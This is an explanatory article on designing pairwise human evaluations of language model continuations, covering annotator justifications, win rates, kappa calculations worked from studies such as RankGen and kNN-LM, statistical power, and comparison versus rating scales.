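# Pairwise human evaluation of language model continuations with written justifications: design and reliability

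## What annotators see, choose and write

In pairwise human evaluation, researchers compare two language models, or two ways of generating text from one model, by asking people to read the results. Each reader sees an opening passage and two continuations, chooses the better one, and in many studies writes a sentence or two explaining the choice. Researchers then calculate each system's win rate, the share of comparisons its text won, and offer it as evidence that a new model or method improves on an old one.

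### Prefixes, continuations and the trouble with scoring them

A language model calculates how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. To produce a passage, software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. The opening text is the prefix (some papers say context or prompt), and the text the model adds is the continuation.

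A decoding method is the rule for picking tokens. Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps those with the highest overall probability. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set threshold, often 0.9. If four candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, a threshold of 0.9 means that only the first three can be drawn.

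Always choosing the most likely token, known as greedy decoding, produces bad, repetitive prose. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) found that 43% of the four-word sequences in greedy continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.5% in human text. One of their sample continuations begins by listing the languages of a song's lyrics, then keeps repeating "Portuguese".

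Perplexity is quick to compute automatically, but it misses this kind of failure. It measures how well a model predicts text that people have already written, and lower is better. A perplexity of 25 means that the model is about as uncertain at each step as if it faced 25 equally likely tokens. In the experiments of Welleck and colleagues, a model with standard training and one of their variants had nearly the same perplexity, 25.64 and 25.42. Yet under greedy search, 44% of the first model's four-word sequences were duplicates, compared with 14% of the second's. Conversely, *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023) studied a technique that lowers perplexity substantially, but readers showed no preference for its output.

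Another option is to compare the continuation with what the human author wrote next. This works tolerably where the range of right answers is narrow, as in translation, but open-ended text has no single right answer. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) gives the example of the question "What are you doing tonight?", which has many good replies with hardly a word in common. A half-finished story can continue in at least as many ways, so a score based on shared words would be low for a good continuation that took the story in a different direction from the author's. Newer automatic measures compare thousands of machine texts with thousands of human ones for overall resemblance. They can rank systems, but they don't show whether a particular continuation follows from its prefix, so researchers still rely on human readers to judge that.

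### One trial, step by step

Each trial begins with a prefix sampled from human writing, usually Wikipedia or old novels. Welleck and colleagues used prefixes of 50 tokens, Wang and colleagues used 100, and Krishna, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *RANKGEN*, used 256, which came to 200 to 250 words on screen. The prefix's length limits what a reader can judge. If it breaks off mid-sentence after 50 tokens, there is little to check beyond grammar and topic, whereas after 250 words a reader can also notice that a furious character has turned affectionate or that a date no longer fits.

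Two systems then continue the same prefix for the same number of tokens. Matching the length keeps annotators from preferring a text for its length and gives both systems the same opportunity to make mistakes. Ideally the systems differ only in what is being tested. They might be the same model with two decoding methods, or with and without an added component.

The researcher next hides which system wrote which text and shuffles the order. Without the shuffle, a reader's habit of picking the first text would count as a preference for the system shown first. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) went further in *PARIKSHA*, which compared chatbot answers, not continuations, in ten Indian languages. They put every model first and second equally often, and repeated 10% of the pairs in reverse order to see whether the verdicts held.

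Studies differ in the question they ask annotators, the people who judge the texts. Welleck and colleagues asked which continuation was more natural, while Krishna and colleagues simply asked which was better. Wang and colleagues also asked which was better, with attention to grammar, fluency, consistency and logic. All three used a forced choice, meaning that annotators had to pick one text, though Wang and colleagues let them mark a choice as hard. Watts and colleagues allowed ties, but told annotators to use them only when necessary.

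After choosing, the annotator writes a justification. Three annotators usually judge each pair, because an odd number of forced choices always produces a majority.

Here is an invented example of a single trial:

> Prefix: The ferry stopped running in October, so Marta had not been to the island house for weeks when her brother telephoned. A pipe had burst, he said. He was in Lisbon until Christmas, and somebody would have to go across and see to it.
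>
> Text 1: She rang Olsen, who still had his boat in the water, and asked what he would charge. Nothing for the crossing, he said, but she would have to bail.
>
> Text 2: She took the morning ferry and was there by ten. The house was quiet. The house was warm, and the house was quiet, and her brother was waiting at the door.
>
> Choice and reason: Text 1. The prefix says the ferry "stopped running in October", but Marta takes it in Text 2. Her brother is also at the house when he is supposed to be in Lisbon. In Text 1, she has a believable way to get across.

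This annotator objected to two contradictions and praised one piece of plotting, but did not mention the repetition in Text 2. A second annotator might also choose Text 1, but only because Text 2 is repetitive. A third might choose Text 2, deciding that a warm house and a brother who cannot be there make a promising ghost story. The vote would be two to one, and only the written reasons would show that the three annotators had judged the texts by different criteria.

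### From dialogues to continuations

Asking annotators for both a choice and a reason came to this field from chatbot research. Li and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research, had annotators read two whole dialogues side by side and pick the better speaker. They strongly encouraged a short justification and discarded the work of anyone who never gave one. Li's two co-authors, Weston and Roller, also worked with Welleck and colleagues, who adapted the procedure to continuations the same year.

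The evaluation tested unlikelihood training, which teaches a model to give less probability to tokens that would repeat earlier text. The annotators were crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform. When both models used beam search, annotators chose the one with the full version of unlikelihood training 41 times and the one with standard training 9 times. Against the standard model with nucleus sampling, the count was 47 to 33, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

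Welleck and colleagues then gave the second comparison to a few fellow researchers, who used the same screen and did not know which system was which. The researchers preferred the new model by 30 to 6, a win rate of 83%, compared with 59% among the earlier group of readers. The paper calls them experts, though they were familiar with language models and were not writers or editors. They may simply have been quicker to spot the faults that such models produce.

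The crowd workers' choices also don't produce a consistent ranking. They split 30 to 30 between human text and an intermediate version of the new method. They favoured the full version over the intermediate one by 38 to 27, but preferred human text to the full version by 46 to 26. Only the last margin is statistically significant, so the inconsistency may be due to the small samples, and a few dozen choices may be too few to establish a ranking.

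All these figures come from the minority of workers who passed a screening. Each worker judged two control pairs, each containing a human continuation and a greedily decoded one, and had to choose the human text in both. In one pair, the machine text repeatedly praised "a film of the highest order". In the other, it described a politician, whom the prefix placed in 1808, setting out to prevent the American Revolutionary War. The screening excluded the 61% of workers who got at least one control wrong and the 4% who gave reasons for fewer than 80% of their choices. In total, 63% failed at least one check.

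Many of those people presumably clicked without reading. Some may have read both texts and missed the historical error, or preferred the machine's version, and the screening could not distinguish them from careless workers. It also favoured workers who mark down repetition, the fault that unlikelihood training is meant to remove. The win rates therefore describe a selected group of readers, although this does not make the result wrong, since most readers dislike repetitive text.

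### What form the reason takes

For Welleck and colleagues the reason was mainly a test of effort. Later studies asked for more and put it to more use.

| Study | Texts under comparison | Reason requested |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Whole dialogues | A short text, strongly encouraged |
| Welleck and colleagues | Continuations of 100 tokens | Some reason, for at least 80% of choices |
| Krishna and colleagues | Continuations of 128 tokens | 1 to 3 sentences, preferably with quotations |
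| Wang and colleagues | Continuations of 150 tokens | 3 to 4 sentences |
| Watts and colleagues | Chatbot answers | 20 to 35 seconds of speech |

Asking annotators for quotations probably matters more than the number of sentences. Krishna and colleagues gave their annotators, mostly English teachers and writers, an example reason about Frodo and Bilbo that compared phrases from the prefix with phrases from each text. Anyone can check a reason like this by going back to the texts and looking for the contradiction, whereas "Text 1 flows better" gives them nothing to check.

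When annotators quote the text in their justifications, it is also easier to see why they disagree. One prefix came from a history of horse racing and described clergymen who denounced gambling. Two annotators chose the continuation that stayed with the clergy and the betting. The third chose the other one because the prefix contained the words "I quote from a trustworthy source" and this continuation opened with a quotation mark. Those words are only an aside in the middle of a sentence, so the third annotator seems to have misread them, but the votes alone would have suggested a difference in taste.

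Longer reasons give annotators room to compare the two texts. An annotator working for Wang and colleagues read a continuation in which a man born in 1584 was still taking up government posts in the 1720s. The annotator ruled it out as impossible and described choosing the other text as a "process of elimination". This choice counts as a full vote in the win rate, though the annotator had little good to say about the chosen text. Wang and colleagues remark that reading such poor text strains annotators and that stronger models might reduce the strain. Their model was a version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and current models rarely make such crude errors. Reasons for preferring one competent text to another are likely to be subtler and harder to check.

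Watts and colleagues had annotators record a spoken explanation in a smartphone app after each choice. The annotators worked for Karya, a data company that recruits largely from rural and marginalised communities in India. At an ordinary speaking pace, a recording of 20 to 35 seconds contains about 45 to 85 words, more than most people would want to type on a phone. Under the guidelines, annotators had to say both why they chose one answer and why they rejected the other, without adding outside facts or explaining the answer's content. Recording speech probably allows more people to take part, but someone must transcribe the recordings before anyone can sort or search them.

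Researchers can also learn why annotators prefer a continuation by asking about each quality separately. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization*, had crowd workers compare continuations for fluency, coherence and informativeness, with ties allowed. Their method beat nucleus sampling 66% to 15% on coherence but only 45% to 30% on informativeness. Such results are easy to tally and show where a method's advantage lies, but they cover only the qualities the researcher thought to ask about, while free-form reasons can include others.

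### Repeatable and right

How useful these evaluations are depends on their reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which it captures what it is meant to capture, which here is the quality of the writing. A method can be reliable without being valid. For example, if every annotator always chose the text with the longer words, they would agree perfectly, but the win rate would measure vocabulary. Li and colleagues, who selected the wording of their questions for high agreement, acknowledge that agreement does not guarantee that crowd workers understand a question as the researcher intended.

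Written reasons, like choices, need to be checked for both consistency and accuracy. An annotator may give the same reason every time and still be wrong about what drove the choice. Studies therefore need to test whether other readers, or the same readers on another day, would make the same choices, and whether those choices and the reasons given for them reflect how good the texts are.

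## How win rates and agreement are calculated, with two worked studies

Researchers give several people the same pairs of continuations and count how often they agree, to find out whether other readers would make the same choices. Krishna and colleagues found a clear winner in their comparison, while Wang and colleagues found none. Both teams published enough figures for readers to redo the calculations by hand. Their language models were far weaker than today's, but the same calculations work for any two systems.

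### Counting wins

Suppose three annotators judge a pair and two of them choose system A. A researcher can record two wins for A and one for B, or take the majority vote and record one win for A. The majority vote usually makes the gap between the systems look wider, because it drops the dissenting vote from every split pair. If A won each of 100 pairs by two votes to one, it would win 67% of the judgments but 100% of the pairs.

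A win rate depends on how the researcher counts ties. In the coherence comparisons of Ji and colleagues, their method won 66%, lost 15% and tied 19%. Its win rate is 66% of all comparisons, 75.5% if each tie counts as half a win, and 81% if the researcher leaves ties out. A forced choice eliminates ties, but some of the recorded wins will then be guesses.

### RankGen: three wins in four

RankGen is a model with 1.2 billion parameters that scores how well a candidate continuation fits a prefix. Krishna and colleagues used it to guide a separate language model. The language model writes 20 candidate fragments of 20 tokens each, RankGen keeps the two it scores highest, and the language model extends those. This repeats until the continuation is complete. The human evaluation compared these continuations with ones produced by plain nucleus sampling from the same language model.

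The team ran this comparison with two language models, GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters) and a version of Google's T5-XXL (11 billion). Each model continued 50 prefixes from Wikipedia and 50 from PG19, a collection of old books. Three annotators judged each of the 200 pairs, for a total of 600 judgments. Each annotator judged all 100 pairs from one model, so the result for each model comes from three people's judgments.

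The study used eight annotators, including those who worked on a related task. Most came from the freelance site Upwork, and two were volunteers. All but one were English teachers or writers, and none did research in computer science. They first took a test of 20 pairs. Each pair contained the true continuation of a prefix and a passage from elsewhere in the same document, and they had to identify the true continuation. About half of the Upwork candidates reached the 80% pass mark. The main task paid $1 a pair, with a $10 bonus after 100 pairs.

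This test kept out careless readers, but it may also have biased the sample. RankGen was trained partly on the same task, separating true continuations from other passages in the same document, so the test selected people who are good at noticing the quality that RankGen promotes. Readers who care more about lively prose than about a close fit with the prefix might have preferred RankGen by a smaller margin.

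| Language model | Prefixes | RankGen's win rate by majority vote | RankGen's win rate by single judgments | Unanimous pairs | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | Books | 80% | 72.0% | 48% | 0.31 |
| GPT-2 medium | Wikipedia | 82% | 78.3% | 60% | 0.49 |
| T5-XXL | Books | 68% | 63.3% | 46% | 0.27 |
| T5-XXL | Wikipedia | 68% | 65.3% | 48% | 0.30 |
| Both | Both | 74.5% | 69.8% | 51% | 0.35 |

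RankGen won in every row, and the overall result is far outside what chance would produce. It helped the weaker language model more, winning 81% of the GPT-2 pairs and 68% of the T5 pairs by majority vote. Krishna and colleagues also mention a slightly stronger preference on Wikipedia than on books, but the majority votes differ by only one pair, with 75 out of 100 for Wikipedia and 74 out of 100 for books.

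### kNN-LM: no winner

The other study, *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, tested kNN-LM. At each step of generation, this method searches a store of existing text for passages that resemble the text so far and mixes the words that followed those passages into the language model's predictions. The study used GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, and gave the retrieved words a weight of 25%. Adding retrieval lowered perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6.

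Three English teachers or editors from Upwork each judged the same 45 pairs, for $50. They chose plain GPT-2 in 51% of their judgments and kNN-LM in 49%. All three agreed on 17 of the 45 pairs, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.17.

The annotators also marked 37% of their decisions as hard. One did so for 22% of the pairs, and the other two for 42% and 47%. All three read the same texts, so the differences reflect how readily each person calls a decision hard, and the marks are a rough guide to how close two texts are.

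### Fleiss' kappa, worked by hand

Two people who flip coins will agree on half of all forced choices. Fleiss' kappa measures how far a group of annotators gets beyond the agreement that chance alone would give:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two annotators, picked at random from those who judged a pair of texts, made the same choice. With three annotators and two options, the vote is either unanimous or two to one. If it is unanimous, any two annotators agree, and the pair scores 1. If it is two to one, only one of the three ways to pick two annotators gives a match, and the pair scores 1/3.

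The calculations from here on were made for this reference from the published figures and do not appear in the papers. In the kNN-LM study, 17 pairs score 1 and the other 28 score 1/3, so observed agreement is (17 + 28/3) ÷ 45 = 0.585.

Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's share of the votes. With shares of 51% and 49%, it is 0.51² + 0.49², or almost exactly 0.5. Kappa is then (0.585 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.17, which matches the published value. This means the annotators' agreement was about a sixth of the way from chance to perfect.

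RankGen's kappa depends on what counts as a label. With 51% of pairs unanimous and 49% split, observed agreement is 0.51 + 0.49/3 = 0.673. If a researcher labels each vote by its position on the screen, "Text 1" or "Text 2", each label gets about half the votes because the order was random. Chance agreement is then about 0.5, and kappa is 0.35. If the researcher instead labels each vote by system, "RankGen" or "nucleus sampling", chance agreement rises to 0.698² + 0.302² = 0.578 because RankGen got 69.8% of the votes, and kappa falls to about 0.23.

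The published kappa of 0.35 is consistent with labels recorded by screen position. The evidence is even stronger for GPT-2 on Wikipedia, where RankGen's lead was largest. There, 60% unanimity gives a kappa of 0.47 when labels are recorded by position, close to the published 0.49, but only 0.22 when they are recorded by system.

Both versions are valid, but they measure agreement against different baselines. Kappa by position compares the annotators with people flipping coins, while kappa by system compares them with people who choose RankGen 70% of the time without looking at the particular pair. A value of 0.23 means that the annotators agreed more than a general preference for RankGen would explain. Anyone comparing kappas from two papers needs to know which labels each used, and many papers don't say.

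### Agreement on pairs and a difference between systems

Annotator agreement and win rate measure different things. If all the annotators agree on every one of 100 pairs, and A wins 50 and B wins 50, kappa is 1 and the win rate is 50%. If A instead has a 70% chance of getting any vote, regardless of the pair, A clearly leads, but kappa by system is zero because knowing one annotator's choice on a pair doesn't help predict another's.

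The RankGen results lie between these extremes. If RankGen had a 69.8% chance of winning every vote, all three annotators would have agreed on about 37% of the pairs (0.698³ + 0.302³ = 0.368). They actually agreed on 51%. Giving each of the four combinations of model and prefix source its own win rate raises the expected figure only to 38%, so most of the difference must come from variation among individual pairs, with one text clearly better in some and the choice close in others.

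The published percentages also imply roughly how the votes fell:

| Votes for RankGen | Pairs, reconstructed | Pairs expected if every vote had the same odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 86 | 68 |
| 2 of 3 | 63 | 88 |
| 1 of 3 | 35 | 38 |
| 0 of 3 | 16 | 6 |

There are more unanimous pairs at both ends than there would be if every pair had the same odds. The bottom row matters most to anyone choosing a system. It shows that all three readers preferred the text written without RankGen on about 16 prefixes, so the 74.5% win rate does not mean that RankGen had a modest advantage on every prefix.

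In the kNN-LM study, the annotators agreed somewhat more than chance, although neither system won. The three annotators were unanimous on 17 of 45 pairs. Three people choosing at random would be unanimous on about 11, and would reach 17 or more only about 4% of the time. This may be partly because nucleus sampling is random, so either system can produce a good or bad text from the same prefix. Readers can then agree that one text is worse even if the systems are equally good on average.

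*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) found the same separation in real data from machine translation. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese systems, seeing one translation at a time rather than comparing pairs. The team measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two people rank the systems identically and −1 when one ranking reverses the other.

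On single documents, the English-Chinese translators agreed less (0.29) than the English-German translators (0.40). When the team ranked the systems over all the documents that two translators shared, the English-Chinese translators agreed more (0.85) than the English-German translators (0.69). Disagreements about particular documents had largely averaged out for English-Chinese, but less so for English-German. Low agreement on individual items is therefore a poor reason by itself to dismiss an overall result.

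### How far off a win rate may be

A win rate from 45 prefixes is an estimate of what annotators would choose over all the prefixes that a researcher might have used. The usual 95% margin of error is

> margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the win rate and n the number of independent judgments. For kNN-LM, with 135 judgments split almost evenly, the margin is about 8 percentage points.

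That margin is too small because the 135 judgments are not independent. Three people read each pair, and if one text starts repeating itself, all three will probably reject it. The second and third votes therefore add less information than votes on new pairs would. To correct for this, statisticians divide the number of judgments by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of annotators per pair and r is the correlation between two votes on the same pair. The kappa for each system is a good estimate of r. For kNN-LM, the divisor is 1 + 2 × 0.17 = 1.34, so the 135 judgments are equivalent to about 101 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 10 points.

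The true win rate of kNN-LM could therefore be anywhere from about 39% to 59%. Wang and colleagues were careful to report no definitive winner, since their human evaluation does not show that the systems are equally good. The paper's broader conclusion relies on automatic measures computed from 5,000 prefixes, which also showed no consistent gain.

The same correction reduces RankGen's 600 judgments to about 410. Its 69.8% then has a margin of 4.4 points, so even the low end of the range is far above 50%. The finer comparisons are less certain because each cell in the majority-vote column is based on 50 pairs and has a margin of 11 to 13 points. The 13-point gap between GPT-2 and T5 has a margin of about 12 points, so it is only slightly larger than chance alone would be likely to produce.

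These margins account for chance in which prefixes the researcher drew, but not in which three annotators took part. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) simulated studies of summary ratings with 100 documents and three judgments per summary, varying the total number of annotators from 3 to 75. When the analysis allowed for differences between individuals, the chance of detecting a real difference dropped sharply if only a few people did all the work. Both RankGen and kNN-LM had three annotators for each language model, so neither gives much basis for a claim about English teachers and writers in general.

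### How many judgments a study needs

The chance that a study finds a statistically significant difference when a real one exists is its power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For a forced choice, the number of independent judgments needed is roughly

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ d²

where d is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. A true win rate of 70% takes only 49 judgments to detect, and 60% takes 196. For 55% the number is 784, because halving the distance quadruples the work. With three annotators per pair and a correlation like kNN-LM's, 784 independent judgments become about 1,050 actual ones, on 350 pairs.

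By this calculation, the kNN-LM study had about a one-in-six chance of detecting a true win rate of 55% for either system, so it would most likely have missed a small but useful improvement. It reached 80% power only for true win rates of 64% or more.

Studies of this size are common. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites an earlier count in which the median human evaluation covered 100 texts and only 23% of papers reported a statistical analysis of their results. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found that when two summarization systems differed by one or two points on an automatic score, a study with 100 items had a statistical power of about 0.20, and one with 500 items about 0.50.

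The problem gets worse as models improve. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* points out that good systems differ less often and in subtler ways, so it takes more judgments to tell them apart. A researcher who compares two current models with the sample sizes used in 2022 should expect many inconclusive results.

### More pairs or more annotators

If the kNN-LM team had been able to pay for twice as many judgments, six annotators on the same 45 pairs would have reduced the margin of error from 9.8 points to 8.1, and three annotators on 90 pairs would have reduced it to 6.9. Even an unlimited number of annotators on 45 pairs would leave a margin of 6 points, because those 45 prefixes might be unusually favorable to one system.

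By the same reasoning, when the total number of judgments is fixed, it is better to use one annotator per pair. If each of the 135 judgments had gone to a different pair, the margin of error would have been 8.4 points, compared with 9.8 for 45 pairs judged three times and 13 for 15 pairs judged nine times.

Riley and colleagues tested this on their translation ratings. They simulated many small studies by drawing subsets of the ratings. When one study found a significant difference between systems, they checked how often a second study ranked those systems the same way. Studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings per translation and half as many documents. The raters were professionals experienced in the task, and the team warns that the advice may apply less to other tasks and to raters without that experience.

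Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, reached the same conclusion by proof. They considered how to find the more accurate of two programs that sort items into two classes, given a limited budget of labels that are sometimes wrong. They showed that it is best to collect one label for each of many items, rather than several labels per item for a majority vote. Choosing between two continuations is a similar but not identical problem, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) describes the theorem as holding for sufficiently large budgets under particular assumptions.

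*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends more workers per item, which seems to be the opposite advice. Its simulations of ratings on a scale found that the most common design, three workers and 100 items, could detect only large differences. But the simulations kept the number of items at 100 while adding workers, so the larger studies also had more judgments in total. The results show that more data helps, but not whether spending the same money on new items would have helped more.

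The best design also depends on what the researcher wants to know. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cheapest mix of items and annotators that gives reproducible results when human disagreement is treated as part of the data. That mix almost always had more than ten annotators per item, and measures that use the full spread of responses benefited most from the extra annotators. A study of how readers divide over each text needs that many annotators per item, but a win rate does not, because it is an average.

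Researchers cannot calculate agreement if each pair is judged only once. A researcher with money for 600 judgments could have three annotators judge each of 100 pairs and one annotator judge each of another 300. This would cover 400 prefixes, twice as many as RankGen's evaluation, with enough overlap to estimate kappa. Spreading the work over more people would also make the result less dependent on any one annotator's habits.

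### When one label dominates

Kappa can be close to zero even when annotators agree on almost everything. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) give an example in *PairPref*, a test of whether AI assistants can tell when a user's stored preference fits the situation. Two annotators checked test materials rather than comparing continuations. For one question, they judged whether each of 200 pairs of situations was properly matched. One annotator accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199.

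The two annotators agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but Cohen's kappa was 0. Cohen's kappa, which is for two annotators, uses the same formula as Fleiss' kappa but estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator chooses each label. Someone who always accepts will agree 99.5% of the time with someone who accepts 99.5% of the time, even if neither looks at the materials. Chance agreement therefore equals observed agreement, which makes kappa 0.

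The same check included two other questions about each of 400 situations. The first was whether the request was natural and answerable. One annotator rejected three situations and the other rejected six, with no overlap, so agreement was 97.75% but kappa was −0.010, slightly worse than chance. The second was whether the stored preference was still valid. Both annotators said yes all 400 times, which left kappa undefined because the formula then divides zero by zero.

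As Lu and colleagues explain, agreement on the common answer does not establish agreement on the exceptions. A kappa of zero means the two annotators gave no sign that they could pick out the same faulty items. But there were hardly any faulty items, and a reader who saw only the kappa would wrongly conclude that the annotators had disagreed throughout.

The same thing happens with three raters. *Comparing Agreement Indices to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability*, a study of how observers record signs of animal welfare, found very low values for kappa-family measures despite high raw agreement. In comparisons of continuations, this happens when one system wins nearly every pair. Suppose three annotators judge 100 pairs, choosing system A unanimously in 90 and by two to one in the other 10. Kappa is −0.03 if their choices are labelled by system, but 0.87 if they are labelled by screen position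 and A appears first and second equally often. Reporting only the first number would make a decisive result look like noise, so a paper should also report the share of unanimous pairs.

Some papers instead report Krippendorff's alpha, which compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance and also works when annotators skip items or rate on a scale. Alpha has the same weakness. *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries* reports an alpha of 0.02 for ratings of language and clarity, but Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.88 for the same ratings.

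Verbal grades for kappa deserve little weight because so much depends on the formula and the labels. Krishna and colleagues call their 0.35 "moderate", and Wang and colleagues call 0.17 "slight". On the best-known scale, which the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, "moderate" begins above 0.40, and 0.35 is only "fair". The cut-offs are conventions that no theory of measurement supports, and they don't adjust for how many labels there were or how evenly the annotators used them. Agreement in RankGen's votes would be "fair" whether they were labelled by position or by system, but in the example with 90 unanimous pairs, the same votes would be "almost perfect" by position and "poor" by system.

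## The view that comparing two texts works better than scoring each

Instead of comparing pairs, annotators can score each continuation, say from 1 to 5, and researchers can average each system's scores. Most human evaluations of generated text used ratings like these when Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) reviewed the field in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*. Those who prefer comparison argue that people are more consistent at judging which of two things is better than at rating how good each one is.

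### Thurstone's argument

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, put this idea into mathematical form. A person who compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions doesn't always pick the same one. Thurstone reasoned that the impression a sample makes must vary around some usual value, and that the share of times one sample wins reveals how far apart the two usual values are:

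> distance = z × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here z is the win rate converted to a position on the normal curve (0 for 50%, about 0.67 for 75%), σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much the impression of each sample varies, and the correlation r measures how much the two impressions rise and fall together.

The case for comparison rests on r, the correlation between a reader's impressions of the two texts. A reader in a generous mood thinks better of both, so the mood largely cancels out when the reader chooses between them. Suppose text A seems half a standard deviation better than text B on average. If the two impressions vary independently, as they might when someone scores the texts on different days, the reader rates A higher 64% of the time. If the reader judges both in the same mood and r is 0.5, that rises to 69%.

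Thurstone also described the opposite effect, in which an unusually fine sample can make its neighbour look worse and so exaggerate the difference between them. He expected this contrast to be slight for complicated things like handwriting and strongest for simple things like weights and shades of grey.

The paper models comparisons but does not test them against ratings. It extends the theory from one judge to a group only if the group is not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features. Readers of fiction may well be split like that, for instance if some reward a strange plot turn and others mark it as an error.

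### Strict and generous annotators

Comparison also removes differences in how strictly people use a scale. Suppose two annotators score the same two texts from 1 to 5:

| Annotator | Text A | Text B | Preferred text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 2 | A |
| Generous | 5 | 4 | A |

A strict annotator might give text A a 3 and text B a 2, while a generous annotator gives them a 5 and a 4. If both annotators score both texts, A averages 4 and B averages 3. But if the strict annotator scores only A and the generous one scores only B, B scores higher, 4 to 3, even though both annotators prefer A.

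A researcher can prevent this and still use scores by having every annotator score both texts and looking at the difference between the two scores. Much of the advantage of comparison therefore comes from having the same person read both texts. Scores still have a maximum, so if the generous annotator had already given B a 5, they could not score A any higher.

*Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) reports figures that separate differences in strictness from other kinds of disagreement. Four groups of 40 crowd workers judged chatbot replies, each group using a different method. For readability, the reliability of six-point ratings was 0.75 excluding differences in strictness and 0.59 including them. When workers instead ranked the replies from best to worst, it was 0.75 both ways. Ranking thus removed the disagreement caused by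 strictness but did not make workers more consistent in other respects.

Another group scored each reply against a human reply fixed at 100. This group's reliability on coherence was 0.92 by either statistic, compared with 0.80 for ranking. Giving people a reference point can apparently improve consistency as much as making them choose between replies.

### Relative and continuous scales in RankME

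*RankME* (2018) had reached a similar result with sentences generated from structured data. Crowd workers judged 100 outputs from each of three systems, using three methods. The first was a six-point scale. The second was magnitude estimation, in which a worker who thinks a sentence is twice as good as a reference sentence gives it twice the reference's number. The third, RankME, combined magnitude estimation with a ranking of all three systems' outputs.

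When workers judged each quality in a separate task, agreement on naturalness was 0.12 with the six-point scale, 0.27 with magnitude estimation and 0.42 with RankME. On overall quality it was 0.41, 0.60 and 0.68. The open-ended scale and the ranking each seem to have raised agreement. On informativeness, where workers could check the sentence against the data, agreement was between 0.78 and 0.82 with all three methods.

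Much of this gain disappeared when workers judged all three qualities in one task. Agreement on naturalness was then 0.11 or lower with every method, and the six-point scale produced the highest agreement on informativeness, at 0.93. Asking about one quality at a time mattered at least as much as the choice between rating and ranking.

### How averaging can reverse a preference

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky criticise ratings using the economic theory of utility, meaning how much value a person gets from something. Averaging scores assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is worth the same as the step from 4 to 5, but annotators may not see it that way.

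Even with equal steps, whole-number scores can put two systems in the wrong order. Suppose an annotator values each text somewhere from 0 to 5 and rounds up to a whole-number score. System X always produces texts worth 2.9, which score 3. Half of system Y's texts are worth 2.1 and half 3.1, so they score 3 and 4. X's texts are worth more on average (2.9 against 2.6), but Y has the higher average score (3.5 against 3). Rounding can cause a reversal only when the true averages are less than a point apart, which is common when a new system improves slightly on an old one.

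A finer scale reduces the rounding problem but not the differences in how people use it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that on a scale of 0 to 100, one person may use only 0 to 10 and another only 90 to 100. Averaging across people is safe if they agree on the best and worst possible texts and give them the same scores. Showing translators a correct and an incorrect translation can fix those endpoints, but nobody can show an annotator the best possible continuation of a story.

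Ethayarajh and Jurafsky don't endorse pairwise comparison of texts either. A system might win most of its comparisons and still be the worse choice because it occasionally produces something offensive or useless. They instead had 90 crowd workers read stories written from five prompts by four sizes of GPT-3 and by people, then estimate the percentage chance that one source was a better writer than another.

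These estimates matched all five results that the team expected, such as each larger model beating the next smaller one. Ratings from 1 to 5 matched only two. Those counts overstate the gap, because two of the ratings' three failures were differences in the expected direction that were not statistically significant, and the ratings separated human stories from the smallest model's more clearly than the estimates did. The third failure was more serious, because the ratings put the largest GPT-3 model above human writers when the team expected no difference.

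### JudgmentBench: lawyers using both methods

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested comparison against detailed scoring, with 51 practising attorneys as annotators. The attorneys had a median of 10 years' experience. The texts were legal documents, not continuations. The 30 tasks resembled the work of large American law firms, such as revising an indemnification clause or drafting questions for a client interview.

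The team had Claude Opus 4.6 write three documents for each task, telling it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including precision, completeness and the handling of ambiguity. An attorney compared the three documents in pairs on some tasks and scored each document with a rubric on others. Legal experts had written each task's rubric, a list of criteria that add or subtract points. No attorney used both methods on the same task.

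| Measure | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments collected | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

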